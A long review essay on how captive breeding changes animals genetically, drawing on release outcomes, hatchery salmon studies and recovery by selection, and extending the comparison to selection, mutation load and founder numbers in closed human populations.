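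The wild population may be too small to give up any animals for captive breeding, and international rules restrict trade in endangered species. Of 148 rare species with international studbooks, only four received animals from the wild in 2005–2006. Most programmes add wild animals early and add fewer later, but Williams and Hoffman report that immigrants slow adaptation more when they arrive in larger numbers after many generations. They recommend adding wild animals only where the wild population can spare them, so the measure is more useful to fish hatcheries than to programmes for nearly extinct species.

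### What programmes use, and what nobody has combined

Williams and Hoffman reviewed 90 articles on captive animals, excluding domestic species and laboratory models such as fruit flies. They found every type of measure in use somewhere, but often for reasons other than slowing adaptation: contraception to control numbers, mean-kinship breeding to preserve diversity and natural enclosures for welfare.

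| Measure | What the review found | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Release after fewer generations | 3 direct studies, 1 simulation | First choice |
| Later breeding | 31 contraception studies | Next, where contraception is safe |
| Freezing | Material from 241 species | After later breeding, because of cost |
| Equal families or mean kinship | 9 studies | Useful for diversity, not shown to limit adaptation |
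| Wild-like housing | 2 studies | For small species |
| Isolated groups | 7 studies | When there are many founders |
| Wild additions | Few studies outside salmon and trout | Only if the wild population can spare them |

Breeders have less experience with slowing adaptation than the counts suggest. Only one of the nine studies of breeding rules, on Chinook salmon, described equal family sizes as a way to slow adaptation. Four of the eight studies of mean kinship applied it to a pedigree in a computer rather than to living animals.

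All the studies analysed one measure at a time, but real programmes use several together, and these can work against each other. Equal family sizes raise N<sub>e</sub>, while isolated groups work by lowering it. Mate choice may remove harmful mutations, but it undoes the balance that mean kinship creates. Later breeding and frozen sperm should combine well with almost anything, but Williams and Hoffman found no test of this. The mouse experiment comes closest to a combined test, because the researchers crossed the two mean-kinship populations at the end. The cross undid the inbreeding but not the adaptation.

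Sauve and colleagues recommend that breeding programmes adopt a statistical method from livestock breeding that uses pedigrees to separate inherited change from the effects of the animals' surroundings. They point out that rich food could hide evolution towards smaller bodies until the animals had to feed themselves after release. The method takes considerable work to set up and needs a good pedigree, though 100 animals or fewer are sometimes enough. It would not slow adaptation, but a zoo that changed its breeding rules could use it to check whether the trend in a trait had changed too.

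## What happens when captive-bred animals return to the wild?

Captive-bred animals have usually done worse after release than wild animals that conservationists moved from one place to another. Frankham cites three surveys that compared the two.

| Survey | Successful with wild-caught animals | Successful with captive-bred animals | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 1989 | 75% | 38% | Questionnaires to practitioners in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States |
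| Wolf and colleagues, 1996 | 71% | 50% | Follow-up to the 1989 survey |
| Fischer and Lindenmayer, 2000 | 31% | 13% | Papers from 12 journals over 20 years |

In all three surveys, releases of wild-caught animals succeeded more often than releases of captive-bred ones, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Overall success rates varied much more between the surveys. Fischer and Lindenmayer's rates are low partly because 47 per cent of their cases had unknown outcomes; about half of the rest succeeded. Success was supposed to mean a self-sustaining population, but Griffith's respondents probably judged their own projects, and Fischer and Lindenmayer did not publish their criteria.

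### Newer surveys

Morris, Brook and colleagues (2021), in *Factors affecting success of conservation translocations of terrestrial vertebrates*, compiled 514 releases of land vertebrates. The success rate rose during the twentieth century and seems to have levelled off at about 75 per cent since around 1990. Projects that released more animals did better, but the benefit was small beyond 20 to 50 animals. Projects in Oceania did worse, possibly because invasive species are hard to control there. Morris and colleagues also considered whether the animals came from captivity, but they emphasise the number of animals released and the region.

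The 75 per cent figure is probably too favourable. More than a third of the cases came from reports in which project staff rated their own work. They rated 109 projects as successful or highly successful, 70 as partially successful and only 9 as failures. Morris and colleagues left out the partial successes, which gives these reports a success rate of 92 per cent. Counting partial successes as failures would lower it to 58 per cent.

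The gap in success between releases of captive-bred and wild-caught animals may have narrowed since 2000. *The endangered brain*, a 2023 review, cites data in which both succeeded around 88 per cent of the time. But *Use of wild–caught individuals as a key factor for success* (2016) found that wild-caught animals gave better results in an analysis of 83 projects in Spain, and it notes that people seldom publish failures. It is hard to tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better releases and how much from looser definitions of success.

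### Why genes are only one possible cause

*Recovery of a nearly extinct Galápagos tortoise despite minimal genetic variation* attributes the poorer results of captive breeding to small population size and genetic adaptation to captivity, but Frankham calls genetic adaptation only one of several possible reasons. His caution seems right, because the groups the surveys compared also differed in other ways. Conservationists often use captive-bred animals because the wild population is too small to spare any, as *Can evolutionary theories of dispersal and senescence predict postrelease survival* explains. A species in that position may also have worse habitat and more enemies than one with plenty of wild animals to move. Captive-bred animals also have less experience of finding food and shelter and avoiding danger.

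*The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023) pooled 821 comparisons between released animals and wild residents of the same species in the same place. The comparisons came from 171 studies of 101 species and covered movement, body condition, growth, survival and reproduction. The released animals had 64 per cent lower odds of doing better than the residents. If half of the residents survived a given year, for example, a difference of that size would mean about 26 per cent of the released animals did.

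Wild-caught animals fell short of the residents by about as much as animals from captivity did, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the move itself. Transport is stressful, and animals in a strange place may wander off or try to get home. Gross and colleagues cite a study in which relocated desert tortoises were in similar condition to residents after four years and had survived about as well, but the relocated males had fathered none of the 92 young whose fathers the researchers could identify.

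Gross and colleagues also found no clear effect of the number of captive generations. This is weak evidence against genetic adaptation, because many studies did not report how long the animals' ancestors had been in captivity, so they had to put everything from one captive generation upwards in a single category. Some of the "wild" residents may also have had captive ancestors, which would hide part of the difference between them and the captive-bred animals.

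Preparing animals before release, through predator training, more natural enclosures, and food or shelter at the release site, seemed to help a great deal. Unprepared animals did much worse than wild residents, while prepared animals did nearly as well. If that is right, a large part of the usual shortfall is not a fixed genetic defect. But few studies compared prepared animals with wild ones, and the margin of error for prepared animals ran from far worse than residents to far better.

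Tasmanian devils provide better evidence that the number of generations in captivity matters. In *Increasing generations in captivity is associated with increased vulnerability of Tasmanian devils* (2017), Grueber, Reid-Wainscoat and colleagues followed captive-raised devils after release and found that those whose ancestors had spent more generations in captivity were more likely to be killed by vehicles. All the devils had grown up in captivity, so a captive upbringing alone cannot explain the difference. The cause could be inherited boldness, or something that captive mothers pass on other than through genes.

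Conservation Evidence's summary of mammal releases also shows how much species differ. It lists lower survival among captive-bred swift foxes and European otters, but captive-born Apennine chamois in Italy had about as many young as wild-caught ones.

### How captive ancestry spreads

When released animals survive and breed with wild ones, their genes enter the wild population. Suppose captive-bred fish make up a fifth of the spawners in a river and each leaves half as many offspring as a wild fish. For every 80 offspring of wild fish there will be 10 of captive-bred fish, so about 11 per cent of the next generation's genes will come from captivity. If the hatchery keeps a closed stock and repeats this for ten generations, only about 31 per cent of the river population's genes will trace back to the original wild fish. This assumes that the descendants of hatchery fish breed as well as the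 others. If they inherit a disadvantage, their genes will spread more slowly, but the population will produce fewer offspring.

Sometimes the genes of released animals hardly spread in the wild population. Spain has released more than 2,000 captive-bred marbled teal, a threatened duck, on its mainland since 2009. *Demographic and conservation genomic assessment of the threatened marbled teal (Marmaronetta angustirostris)* found no widespread European zoo ancestry in the Spanish wild population, though one wild bird carried a genetic variant that probably came from zoo stock. The released birds may have died or failed to breed, selection may have removed their descendants, or repeated mating with wild birds may have diluted their genes. Any of these would protect the wild birds' genes, but if the released birds died before breeding, the programme achieved very little.

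In *Carry-over effect of captive breeding reduces reproductive fitness of wild-born descendants*, Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2009) compared steelhead born in the Hood River. Fish with two hatchery-born parents had 37 per cent of the reproductive success of fish with two wild-born parents, while fish with one hatchery-born parent had 87 per cent.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm to a population. If half the spawners came from a hatchery, all the fish mated at random and all pairs left equal numbers of young, a quarter of the next generation would have two hatchery parents and half would have one. That generation's average reproductive success would be about 78 per cent of a wild population's.

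Having one hatchery parent did much less than half the harm of having two. If the harm were additive, fish with one hatchery parent would have been at about 68 per cent. The higher observed figure would fit Frankham's view that the variants responsible are partly recessive, because the wild parent supplies a working copy of the gene. Inbreeding is an unlikely cause of the gap in the 2007 comparison, but it could also produce the pattern here, because two hatchery fish are more likely to be siblings than a hatchery fish and a wild one.

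### Farmed salmon

Farmed salmon have changed more than most hatchery fish, because breeders also select them deliberately. They regularly escape from their cages, and Frankham cites two studies that estimated their fitness in the wild. Fleming and colleagues (2000) estimated it at 16 per cent of the fitness of wild fish, and McGinnity and colleagues (2003) at 2 to 4 per cent.

These figures reflect both deliberate selection and life in captivity, so they do not show the effect of captivity alone. But some hatchery fish that were not bred for food have done almost as badly. Frankham cites a 1990 study by Leider and colleagues in which the lifetime success of hatchery stocks was 5 to 15 per cent of that of wild fish, similar to the old winter-run stock on the Hood River.

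Escaped farmed fish can still harm wild fish when their own lifetime success is poor. O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues (2020) point out in *Captive-bred Atlantic salmon released into the wild have fewer offspring* that the young of farmed salmon can outcompete wild young early in life. If most of the farmed young then die before breeding, they may have taken food and territory from wild fish that would have survived.

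### A whole population at Burrishoole

O'Sullivan and colleagues studied ranched salmon, which hatchery staff release as smolts and try to recapture as adults. A ranching programme at Burrishoole in Ireland has run since the 1960s, mostly with fish of local ancestry. Some returning fish got past the traps or were let through, and could spawn in the wild.

The researchers used DNA to count the adult offspring of fish from six spawning years between 1977 and 1989. On average, captive-bred fish had 36 per cent of the lifetime reproductive success of wild-bred fish. The figure was 30 per cent for females and 67 per cent for males, but it varied widely between years, especially for males. Captive-bred females do worse than wild-bred ones even though they lay about 1.4 times as many eggs. Their eggs are smaller, which probably makes the fry more likely to die.

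The figure of 36 per cent probably exaggerates the gap. Staff sampled about 95 per cent of the captive-bred fish on their way upstream, before spawning, but about 94 per cent of the wild-bred fish on their way back to sea. The comparison therefore mostly missed wild-bred fish that died in the river before or soon after spawning, while captive-bred fish that died there counted as having no offspring. Among fish with at least one returning offspring, captive-bred fish were 81 per cent as successful as wild-bred ones. This comparison avoids the sampling problem but also leaves out real failures to breed, so the true figure is probably between 36 and 81 per cent.

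O'Sullivan and colleagues then measured the productivity of the whole population over 43 years, as the number of returning adult offspring per potential spawner, allowing for crowding. Captive-bred fish made up between 1 and 59 per cent of the spawners, and productivity was lower in years when their share was higher. At the average share of 15 per cent, productivity was about 10 per cent lower than the model predicts for a purely wild population. The share of captive-bred fish explained only about a tenth of the variation in productivity between years, but the relationship was statistically significant.

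This result does not show that the captive-bred fish reduced the number of salmon. Suppose there are 85 wild fish and 15 captive-bred fish, and each captive-bred fish leaves 36 per cent as many offspring as a wild one. The average number of offspring per spawner falls by 9.6 per cent, almost exactly the loss that the researchers found, even if the captive-bred fish do no harm to the wild ones. The total number of offspring would rise slightly. It would fall only if the young of captive-bred fish displaced those of wild fish or weakened later generations by interbreeding.

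Both seem likely in a crowded river, but the productivity figures do not establish either. The evidence for inherited harm at Burrishoole is also weak. River-born fish with captive-bred parents tended to have fewer offspring, but the difference was not statistically significant. The steelhead data are better evidence that the harm lasts beyond the released fish.

### Does natural selection reverse the change?

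Once releases stop, natural selection should favour the animals best suited to the wild. How long this takes depends mainly on how strong the selection is and whether the wild variants are still present. Suppose captivity has reduced a useful variant to a frequency of 10 per cent. If each copy raises fitness in the wild by 5 per cent, selection takes about 90 generations to bring the variant back to 90 per cent. If each copy raises fitness by 20 per cent, it takes about 24. For steelhead, which have a generation of roughly four years, that is about 360 years in the first case and about a century in the second.

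Fitness did not recover after one generation of natural rearing, Araki told Scientific American in *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool*. Some people had expected it to, which was reasonable given how quickly it had been lost. The result rules out an immediate recovery, but it is little evidence of what would happen over ten or twenty generations.

Willoughby and Christie (2019), in *Long‐term demographic and genetic effects of releasing captive‐born individuals into the wild*, simulated a much longer period. They modelled individual coho salmon, western toads, golden lion tamarins and whooping cranes, with and without releases of captive-born animals, and compared the populations 100 years after the releases ended. Populations that had received even slightly less fit captive-born animals were typically smaller and less genetically diverse if the disadvantage was heritable and crowding continued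 to limit the population. Coho usually live three years, so 100 years is more than 30 generations for them.

If a habitat already holds as many animals as it can support, released animals add few extra adults, and their young take places that the young of wild animals would have filled. When the releases stop, the population is no larger than before, and some of its animals carry genes that suit captivity.

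The losses were smaller in species that live longer and replace their populations more slowly, and in programmes that released animals for fewer years or avoided breeding from animals with captive ancestry. Relying on selection in the wild to remove the less fit animals limited some of the loss in numbers but greatly reduced neutral genetic diversity, meaning variation that does not affect fitness. The less fit animals leave fewer descendants, so their other genes are lost along with the harmful ones.

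The simulations depend on assumptions about how much of the disadvantage is heritable, which is the hardest quantity to measure in real populations. They are better evidence that a small inherited disadvantage can matter for a long time than of how long a particular population would take to recover.

Slow recovery also makes the damage harder to detect. In *Captive ancestry upwardly biases estimates of relative reproductive success*, Willoughby and Christie show that released animals look fitter than they are when captive ancestry has already weakened the "wild" population they are compared with, as may have happened at Little Sheep Creek. If released fish have half the success of the original wild fish, but the river population has fallen to 80 per cent, the released fish will appear to have 62.5 per cent of wild success. The longer a programme runs, the better its fish will seem to do,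 even if they haven't improved.

There is a little direct evidence on later generations. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* (Derry, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) combined the few available studies of different conservation strategies. Adding animals simply to raise numbers generally reduced fitness, both immediately and after several generations. Bringing new genetic variation into an inbred population weakly increased fitness over time. Releases can therefore help or harm a population, depending on whether inbreeding or poor adaptation is the bigger problem.

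### Feral animals

Feral dogs, cats and pigs are the best evidence that populations with captive ancestry can survive in the wild, because their ancestors spent thousands of years under domestication, far longer than any zoo or hatchery stock has spent in captivity. Gering and colleagues also describe feral chickens whose numbers have recently grown exponentially, including in places where wild birds of the same species already lived at low density. This suggests that domestication does not always leave animals unable to compete.

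These animals had some advantages that a released zoo animal may lack. Many settled outside their species' native range or in places that people had already altered, where they might meet fewer enemies or find more food. Many feral cats and dogs still live partly on human garbage. Gering and colleagues conclude that the lasting effects of domestication vary widely among feral populations, and that researchers need to find out why.

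Animals can succeed in the wild without returning to what their ancestors were. Selection in a feral population can act only on variants from its founders, variants gained through interbreeding, and new mutations. Dogs and horses carry an excess of harmful mutations from domestication, and some of these could persist in feral populations for a long time. Gering and colleagues also note that some effects of captivity, such as antibiotic resistance, can persist in the animals' gut bacteria.

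### Recovering fitness and recovering the original genes

A population can become fit for the wild again without regaining the gene variants it had before. If captivity removed a variant that made a fish wary of birds, its descendants might become wary again through changes in other genes, or survive by hiding under banks. Biologists who only counted the fish would see a full recovery and not know that the original variant was still missing.

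The original variant is much harder to get back. If no living animal carries it, only the same mutation can recreate it. If the chance of that is one in 100 million per gene copy per generation, a population of 500 animals, with 1,000 copies of the gene, would produce the mutation about once in 100,000 generations, and it would usually disappear by chance soon afterwards. In practice, the variant returns only if another population or a frozen sample still carries it, so Lynch and O'Hely treat variants that captivity has completely replaced as permanently lost.

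A population can recover in numbers without regaining genetic variation. Captive breeding brought one kind of Galápagos tortoise back from near extinction despite its minimal genetic variation. The tortoises can evidently live and breed on their island as it is now, but if the climate changes or a new disease arrives, selection will have little variation to act on.

Captivity can also preserve variants that the wild population has lost. *Can genetic rescue help save Arabia's last big cat?* estimates that releasing six captive-bred leopards of Omani descent would raise the wild population's average number of distinct variants at the DNA markers studied by 29 per cent, from 19.0 to 24.6. Using captive leopards of purely Yemeni descent instead would raise it by 38 per cent. Such markers generally have no effect on fitness, so the estimates show how much lost variation the captive leopards could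 return, but not whether they would survive long enough to pass it on.

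## How fast could a closed or managed human population evolve?

Human generations are longer than those of most captive animals. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, the average age at childbirth was 27.5 for women and 30 for men, according to Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*. At about 28 years per generation, eight generations take about 220 years and 25 take 700. The table converts some of the changes in captive animals to human timescales.

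| Change in captivity | Generations | Same number of human generations |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchery steelhead breed less well in rivers | 1 | 28 years |
| Houbara hens lay twice as many eggs | 5 | 140 years |
| Fruit flies double their fitness in captivity | 8 | 220 years |
| Norway rats breed earlier and have more litters | 25 | 700 years |
| Fruit flies lose most of their fitness in wild-like conditions | 50 | 1,400 years |
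| Large white butterflies become heavier, with smaller wings | 100–150 | 2,800–4,200 years |

The last column would predict human evolution only if people faced selection as strong as the animals did, and they almost certainly would not. The 2010 review *Measuring selection in contemporary human populations* points out that most human traits are heritable enough to respond to selection. The main difference is therefore in the selection differential, the other term of the breeder's equation, which cannot be large when most people have similar numbers of children.

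### How much room selection has

The geneticist James Crow devised an index of how strong selection in a population could possibly be:

I = V / W̄²

Crow's opportunity for selection, I = V/W̄², is the variance in the number of offspring divided by the square of the average number. It is zero if everyone has the same number of offspring. A trait's selection differential, measured in standard deviations, equals √I multiplied by the correlation between the trait and the number of offspring. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the selection differential cannot exceed √I.

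Suppose ten women have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 children. The average is 2 and the variance is 1.2, so the index is 1.2 ÷ 2² = 0.3. Ten female steelhead might also average 2 returning offspring, but with eight leaving none, one leaving 5 and one leaving 15. The variance is then 21 and the index is 5.25. Selection could shift a trait by at most 0.55 standard deviations among the women and 2.3 among the fish, before heritability reduces the response.

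The gap is far wider if the count starts with the egg. If each egg scores 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, and a share p survives, the average score is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the index is (1 − p)/p. For a steelhead that lays 5,000 eggs, two of which become breeding adults, the index is about 2,500. For a human population in which 99 per cent of newborns reach adulthood, it is about 0.01. A hatchery saves most of the eggs, but if only 2 per cent of released smolts return, the index for that stage is still 49.

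Most of these deaths are due to bad luck. A flood that buries a nest kills every egg in it, whatever its genes, so the index measures only the opportunity for selection. But when so many fish die, even a modest inherited advantage can matter a lot.

Humans do have heavy losses before birth. Only about 30 per cent of conceptions end in a live birth, according to Harvard Medical School's *Natural Selection Against Disease-Causing Mutations in Humans is Ongoing*. That gives an index of about 2.3 for this stage, which good food and medicine after birth would not change.

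Family sizes in real populations are more uneven than in the example of ten women. Among Americans born between 1931 and 1953, women had an average of 2.57 children with a standard deviation of 1.63, and men had 2.45 with a standard deviation of 1.60 (Beauchamp, *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, 2016). The index is therefore 0.40 for women and 0.43 for men, and the ceilings are about 0.63 and 0.65 standard deviations.

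Management could change these figures greatly. If a fifth of the people had all the children, ten each, the average would still be two, but the index would be 4, close to that of the spawning steelhead. If everyone had exactly two, the index would be zero. So for people, the rules about who has children matter more than the length of captivity.

### Selection in living people

Selection on present-day people is weak but measurable. In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) used data from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following the health of people in a Massachusetts town in 1948. They measured how women's traits were related to their number of children, estimated how much of the variation in those traits was genetic, and predicted how the traits would evolve.

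TIME's *Darwin lives modern humans are still evolving* reports a ten-generation projection based on 2,238 women past menopause. If nothing else changed, their descendants would be 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier, have their first child five months earlier and reach menopause ten months later. TIME dates this to 2409, but the team leader gives 2309 in Yale Alumni Magazine's *We're not there yet*, and the earlier date fits ten generations much better. Height would fall by 2 mm per generation, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

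Later studies used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Beauchamp calculated scores for body mass index, education, blood glucose, height, schizophrenia, cholesterol and, in women, age at first menstruation. The clearest result was that people with higher education scores had fewer children. The average education score fell by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Assuming that the heritability of education is 0.4, Beauchamp converted this to a loss of 1.3 months of education per generation for women and 1.5 months for men. The uncertainty ranges were about half a month to two months for women and a third of a month to almost three months for men.

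Kong and colleagues tracked a genetic score for education in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.028 per generation. The score explained only 3.7 per cent of the variation in education, and the researchers suggest that the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast. People with high scores had fewer children, mainly because they started having them later. When the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between score and number of children disappeared among women.

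These rates are about a twentieth of the ceiling set by Crow's index. Evolution was far faster in a historical Canadian population with large families and stable conditions. According to *The Biodemography of Fertility*, Milot and colleagues found that selection had lowered the age at first birth there by about three years over 140 years. That is about seven months per generation, some 14 times the Framingham projection for the same trait. A closed population without contraception might be more like the Canadian one than like modern Massachusetts.

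| Population | Trait | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham women | Height | 2 mm shorter (predicted) |
| Framingham women | Age at menopause | 1 month later (predicted) |
| Framingham women | Age at first birth | 2 weeks earlier (predicted) |
| Americans born 1931–1953 | Genetic component of education | 1.3 to 1.5 months less |
| Icelanders born 1910–1990 | Education score | 0.028 standard deviations lower |
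| Historical Canadian population | Age at first birth | About 7 months earlier |

### Why these figures are hard to project

Scores and fertility records can mislead when the people sampled do not represent the population. People with high education scores live longer, so a sample of old people contains too many of them. In Iceland this made the score seem to fall by 0.018 standard deviations per decade, nearly twice the researchers' final estimate. Volunteers can be unrepresentative too. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, studied 33 scores in 409,629 British people, and weighting the sample to resemble the eligible population raised their estimates of selection by 48 per cent on average.

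A polygenic score can also reflect family circumstances that go with certain variants, because educated parents pass on their genes and also tend to raise their children in homes with more books. Why people with a given score have more children doesn't matter for predicting the next generation's scores, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the pattern will last.

Selection in humans is unlikely to keep the same direction. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that it was concentrated among people with lower incomes, less education and earlier first births, and that it reversed among older parents. They explain this by the economics of having children. A higher wage makes children more affordable, but parents also give up more income for the time they spend raising them, and the balance differs between groups. Selection on education could therefore change direction if childcare prices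 changed.

This selection may already have weakened in the United States. Beauchamp's estimate was −0.038 standard deviations for women born between 1931 and 1941, but −0.001 for those born between 1948 and 1953. The later group was small and the margin of error wide, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if it is, multiplying one generation's change by 25 would be a mistake. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports conflicting data on education and income, and a lack of information about African and Asian populations.

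Selection can also keep a trait stable. Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, concluded from British data that selection against extremes is widespread but weaker than in other species. Such selection would slow any drift away from the average.

### The dispute over harmful mutations

Weaker selection might also change people by letting harmful mutations build up, as the geneticist Hermann Muller warned in 1950. *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics*, by the philosopher Matthew Maxwell, retells Muller's comparison with a delivery firm. If the firm buys two trucks a year and each lasts three years, it has six trucks. If the trucks last longer, the fleet grows. Harmful mutations also arrive at a steady rate, and medicine lets them persist for more generations.

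Muller thought that the 2.3 children of an average Western couple were the survivors of about three conceptions. He calculated that if the number of harmful mutations doubled, survival would fall from about 0.8 to 0.6 and the couple would have 1.8 children, too few to replace themselves. The geneticist Bruce Wallace objected that Muller had treated human birth rates as fixed. They depend on conditions such as crowding, and couples with birth control can have another child if they lose one.

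Michael Lynch, co-author of the model of sheltered mutations described earlier, applied modern estimates to the argument in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016). A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1 per cent of them are harmful, each harmful one reduces fitness by about 1 per cent, and selection no longer removes them, fitness falls by about 1 per cent per generation (100 × 0.01 × 1 per cent). Lynch says a less conservative calculation gives up to 5 per cent.

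He checked this against an experiment on mice with a mutation rate about 6.7 times the human one. The mice had 3.35 per cent fewer offspring per mating each generation, which implies a decline of about 0.5 per cent at the human mutation rate.

| Loss per generation | Loss after 8 generations (220 years) | After 25 (700 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (from the mice) | 4% | 12% |
| 1% (Lynch's main estimate) | 8% | 22% |
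| 5% (his upper figure) | 34% | 72% |

These totals assume that selection against mild mutations has stopped completely. Lynch also considers a case in which medicine removes 90 per cent of it. Mutations that used to reduce fitness by 1 per cent would eventually become ten times as common, but they would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years, to get halfway there. The early losses would still be almost as fast as with no selection.

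The mouse experiment is weak evidence. Maxwell is only half right that it tested a higher mutation rate rather than relaxed selection, because the researchers mated brothers with sisters to make selection ineffective. But inbreeding also exposes recessive mutations, which would mostly stay hidden in a large human population, so the mice probably declined more than humans would. Most of their decline also happened in the first six generations.

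Maxwell's main criticism is that fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes used to kill children, but with insulin, diabetics have nearly as many children as other people. A variant that contributes to diabetes therefore reduces fitness only slightly today, and it makes no sense to count it as if it were still as harmful as it was in the ancient environment, unless there is some reason to treat that environment as the standard. Crow made a similar point about poor eyesight, asking who worries about having to wear spectacles.

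This seems right about current fitness, but it does not remove Lynch's worry about dependence. A population that needs more and more medicine is worse off if the medicine fails, just as captive animals can do well until they are released. The dispute is largely about how much weight to give that possibility.

There is also evidence that selection continues. In samples from Europe, Asia and Africa, Sohail and colleagues found fewer people than expected with many highly damaging mutations, as the Harvard page reports. Since few people in industrial countries now die before having children, this selection probably acts before birth or through differences in fertility. Arslan and colleagues found in 2017 that children of older fathers, who pass on more new mutations, survived and reproduced less well in four Western populations, including one from the twentieth century. The researchers did not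 expect mutations to build up to an unbearable level.

Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and Fernandes (2018), in *Mutation accumulation is still potentially problematic, despite declining paternal age*, replied that such selection may be too weak. Arslan, Willführ and colleagues (2018) answered, in the words of their title, that relaxed selection is best studied empirically. Lynch himself calls for standard measurements over several generations. Maxwell criticises Woodley of Menie's related work on falling intelligence for using social status as a stand-in for intelligence and for assuming the decline it was meant to measure.

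*The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* cites simulations in which humanity survives even 10 to 100 harmful mutations per person per generation, as long as people with fewer mutations outcompete people with more. This kind of selection does not set a fixed survival rate. A simpler model, in which each mutation reduces survival regardless of what happens to anyone else, predicts too few survivors. Under that model, if each person receives 2.2 new harmful mutations, only 11 per cent of conceptions should reach adulthood, according to *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*. Couples would need about 18 conceptions to raise two children, far more than they actually need.

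### How eugenicists used the argument

Muller concluded that the only alternative to a return of harsh natural selection was "purposive control over reproduction". He avoided the word eugenics, but Maxwell says that is what he was proposing. The historian Amir Teicher has traced the term "load" to German eugenic programmes. Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised some 400,000 people and American states sterilised more than 60,000, often citing the supposed decline of the population as justification.

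Lynch does not advocate eugenics and says scientists have a responsibility to present the facts. Maxwell answers that Lynch does nothing to avoid the eugenic conclusion, and that the phrase "baseline performance" is a value judgment presented as biology.

Even Lynch's figures do not justify eugenic policy. Every newborn has about 100 new mutations, and nobody can pick out the mildly harmful ones, so stopping some group of people from having children would do little about their build-up. Screening could do more against single variants with large effects. Lynch calculates that if a fifth of the population screened for such a variant and did not pass it on, it would become about 21 times rarer, and would get halfway there in three generations.

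### How many founders a closed population needs

In a small closed population, chance and inbreeding can matter more than selection. On the Pacific atoll of Pingelap, for example, a typhoon in about 1775 left roughly 20 survivors. Today roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the islanders are completely colour-blind, a recessive condition that is very rare elsewhere. If one survivor carried the variant, its frequency was 2.5 per cent then, and it must now be over 20 per cent to produce so many cases. That rise took about eight generations and did not require colour-blindness to be useful.

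Researchers have estimated safe numbers for spaceships whose crews would live and die on the way to another star. Their answers differ by a factor of several hundred:

- The anthropologist John Moore estimated in 2002 that 160 people would be enough for a voyage of 200 years, or 80 with strict rules about when to marry and have children.
- Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, estimated in 2014 that a voyage of about 150 years needs 14,000 to 44,000 people, and recommended 40,000.
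- Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years in 2018 and found that 98 people could be enough if the crew avoided inbreeding.

Smith's figure is high partly because he allows for a disaster that kills much of the crew. Without one, so short a trip does not need tens of thousands of people for genetic reasons. If Moore's 160 people had an N<sub>e</sub> of 80, their average inbreeding would be about 4 per cent after seven generations, less than the 6.25 per cent found in children of first cousins. Children of first cousins are about 3.5 percentage points more likely than others to die before adulthood, so inbreeding would cause some extra deaths, but the crew could withstand them.

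The 98 founders look too few for 6,300 years, or 225 generations. The crew could grow after departure, but even at an N<sub>e</sub> of 250 it would lose about 36 per cent of its genetic diversity. Forbidding marriage between close relatives cannot prevent this loss, just as careful pairing cannot prevent it in a closed herd. On a simple proportional estimate, that level of inbreeding would raise mortality before adulthood by about 20 percentage points. The real figure might be lower, because slow inbreeding gives selection time to remove the most harmful variants.

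A larger crew would adapt more to life on the ship, as large captive herds do to zoos, but the difference would be small over a few centuries. Frozen sperm and embryos would let a small crew carry much more genetic variation than its own members have.

### Have humans already domesticated themselves?

Some anthropologists think that humans have already undergone something like domestication, without a keeper. Richard Wrangham, in his 2019 book *The Goodness Paradox*, argues that once people could use language to conspire, groups of men killed the most violent and domineering men among them. Over about 300,000 years, this would have selected against hot-tempered aggression. Wrangham accepts that people remain very good at planned violence, which the killings required.

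The evidence is mostly anatomical. Modern humans have smaller faces and teeth, weaker brow ridges and smaller differences between the sexes than earlier humans did. Domestic animals often differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways. Zanella and colleagues also found in 2019 that a gene called BAZ1B influences embryonic cells that help form the face, and that many of the genes it regulates carry changes common in modern humans but absent in Neanderthals.

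The self-domestication hypothesis has serious weaknesses. Cooked and softer food could explain smaller teeth and jaws without any change in temper. Nobody can tell from a skull how easily someone lost their temper, and nobody knows how often early humans executed bullies or how many children those bullies already had. The BAZ1B result connects genes to faces much more directly than to behaviour.

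The comparison with animals is also shaky. The best-known evidence that tameness brings physical changes with it is the Russian fox experiment. But Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes came from fur farms, where breeders had already selected them for generations, and that some of the supposed new traits existed before the experiment. They also found that few domestic species have the whole set of traits. Darwin thought it wrong to call humans domesticated in the strict sense, because nobody had controlled their breeding for long.

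Even if Wrangham is right, his hypothesis suggests that people change slowly, over 300,000 years or more than 10,000 generations. The fox breeders got clearly tamer animals in about ten generations because they selected much more strongly, letting only about a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males breed. No known human society has come close to that level of selection.

### Culture changes faster

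Genes pass only from parents to children, about once in 28 years. Habits and skills can spread between any two people within a day, and a whole population can drop them within a lifetime. In Beauchamp's data, Americans born in the early 1930s had about three children each, and those born around 1950 had about two. That is a fall of roughly 0.6 standard deviations in less than one generation, about 20 times the genetic change in the education score.

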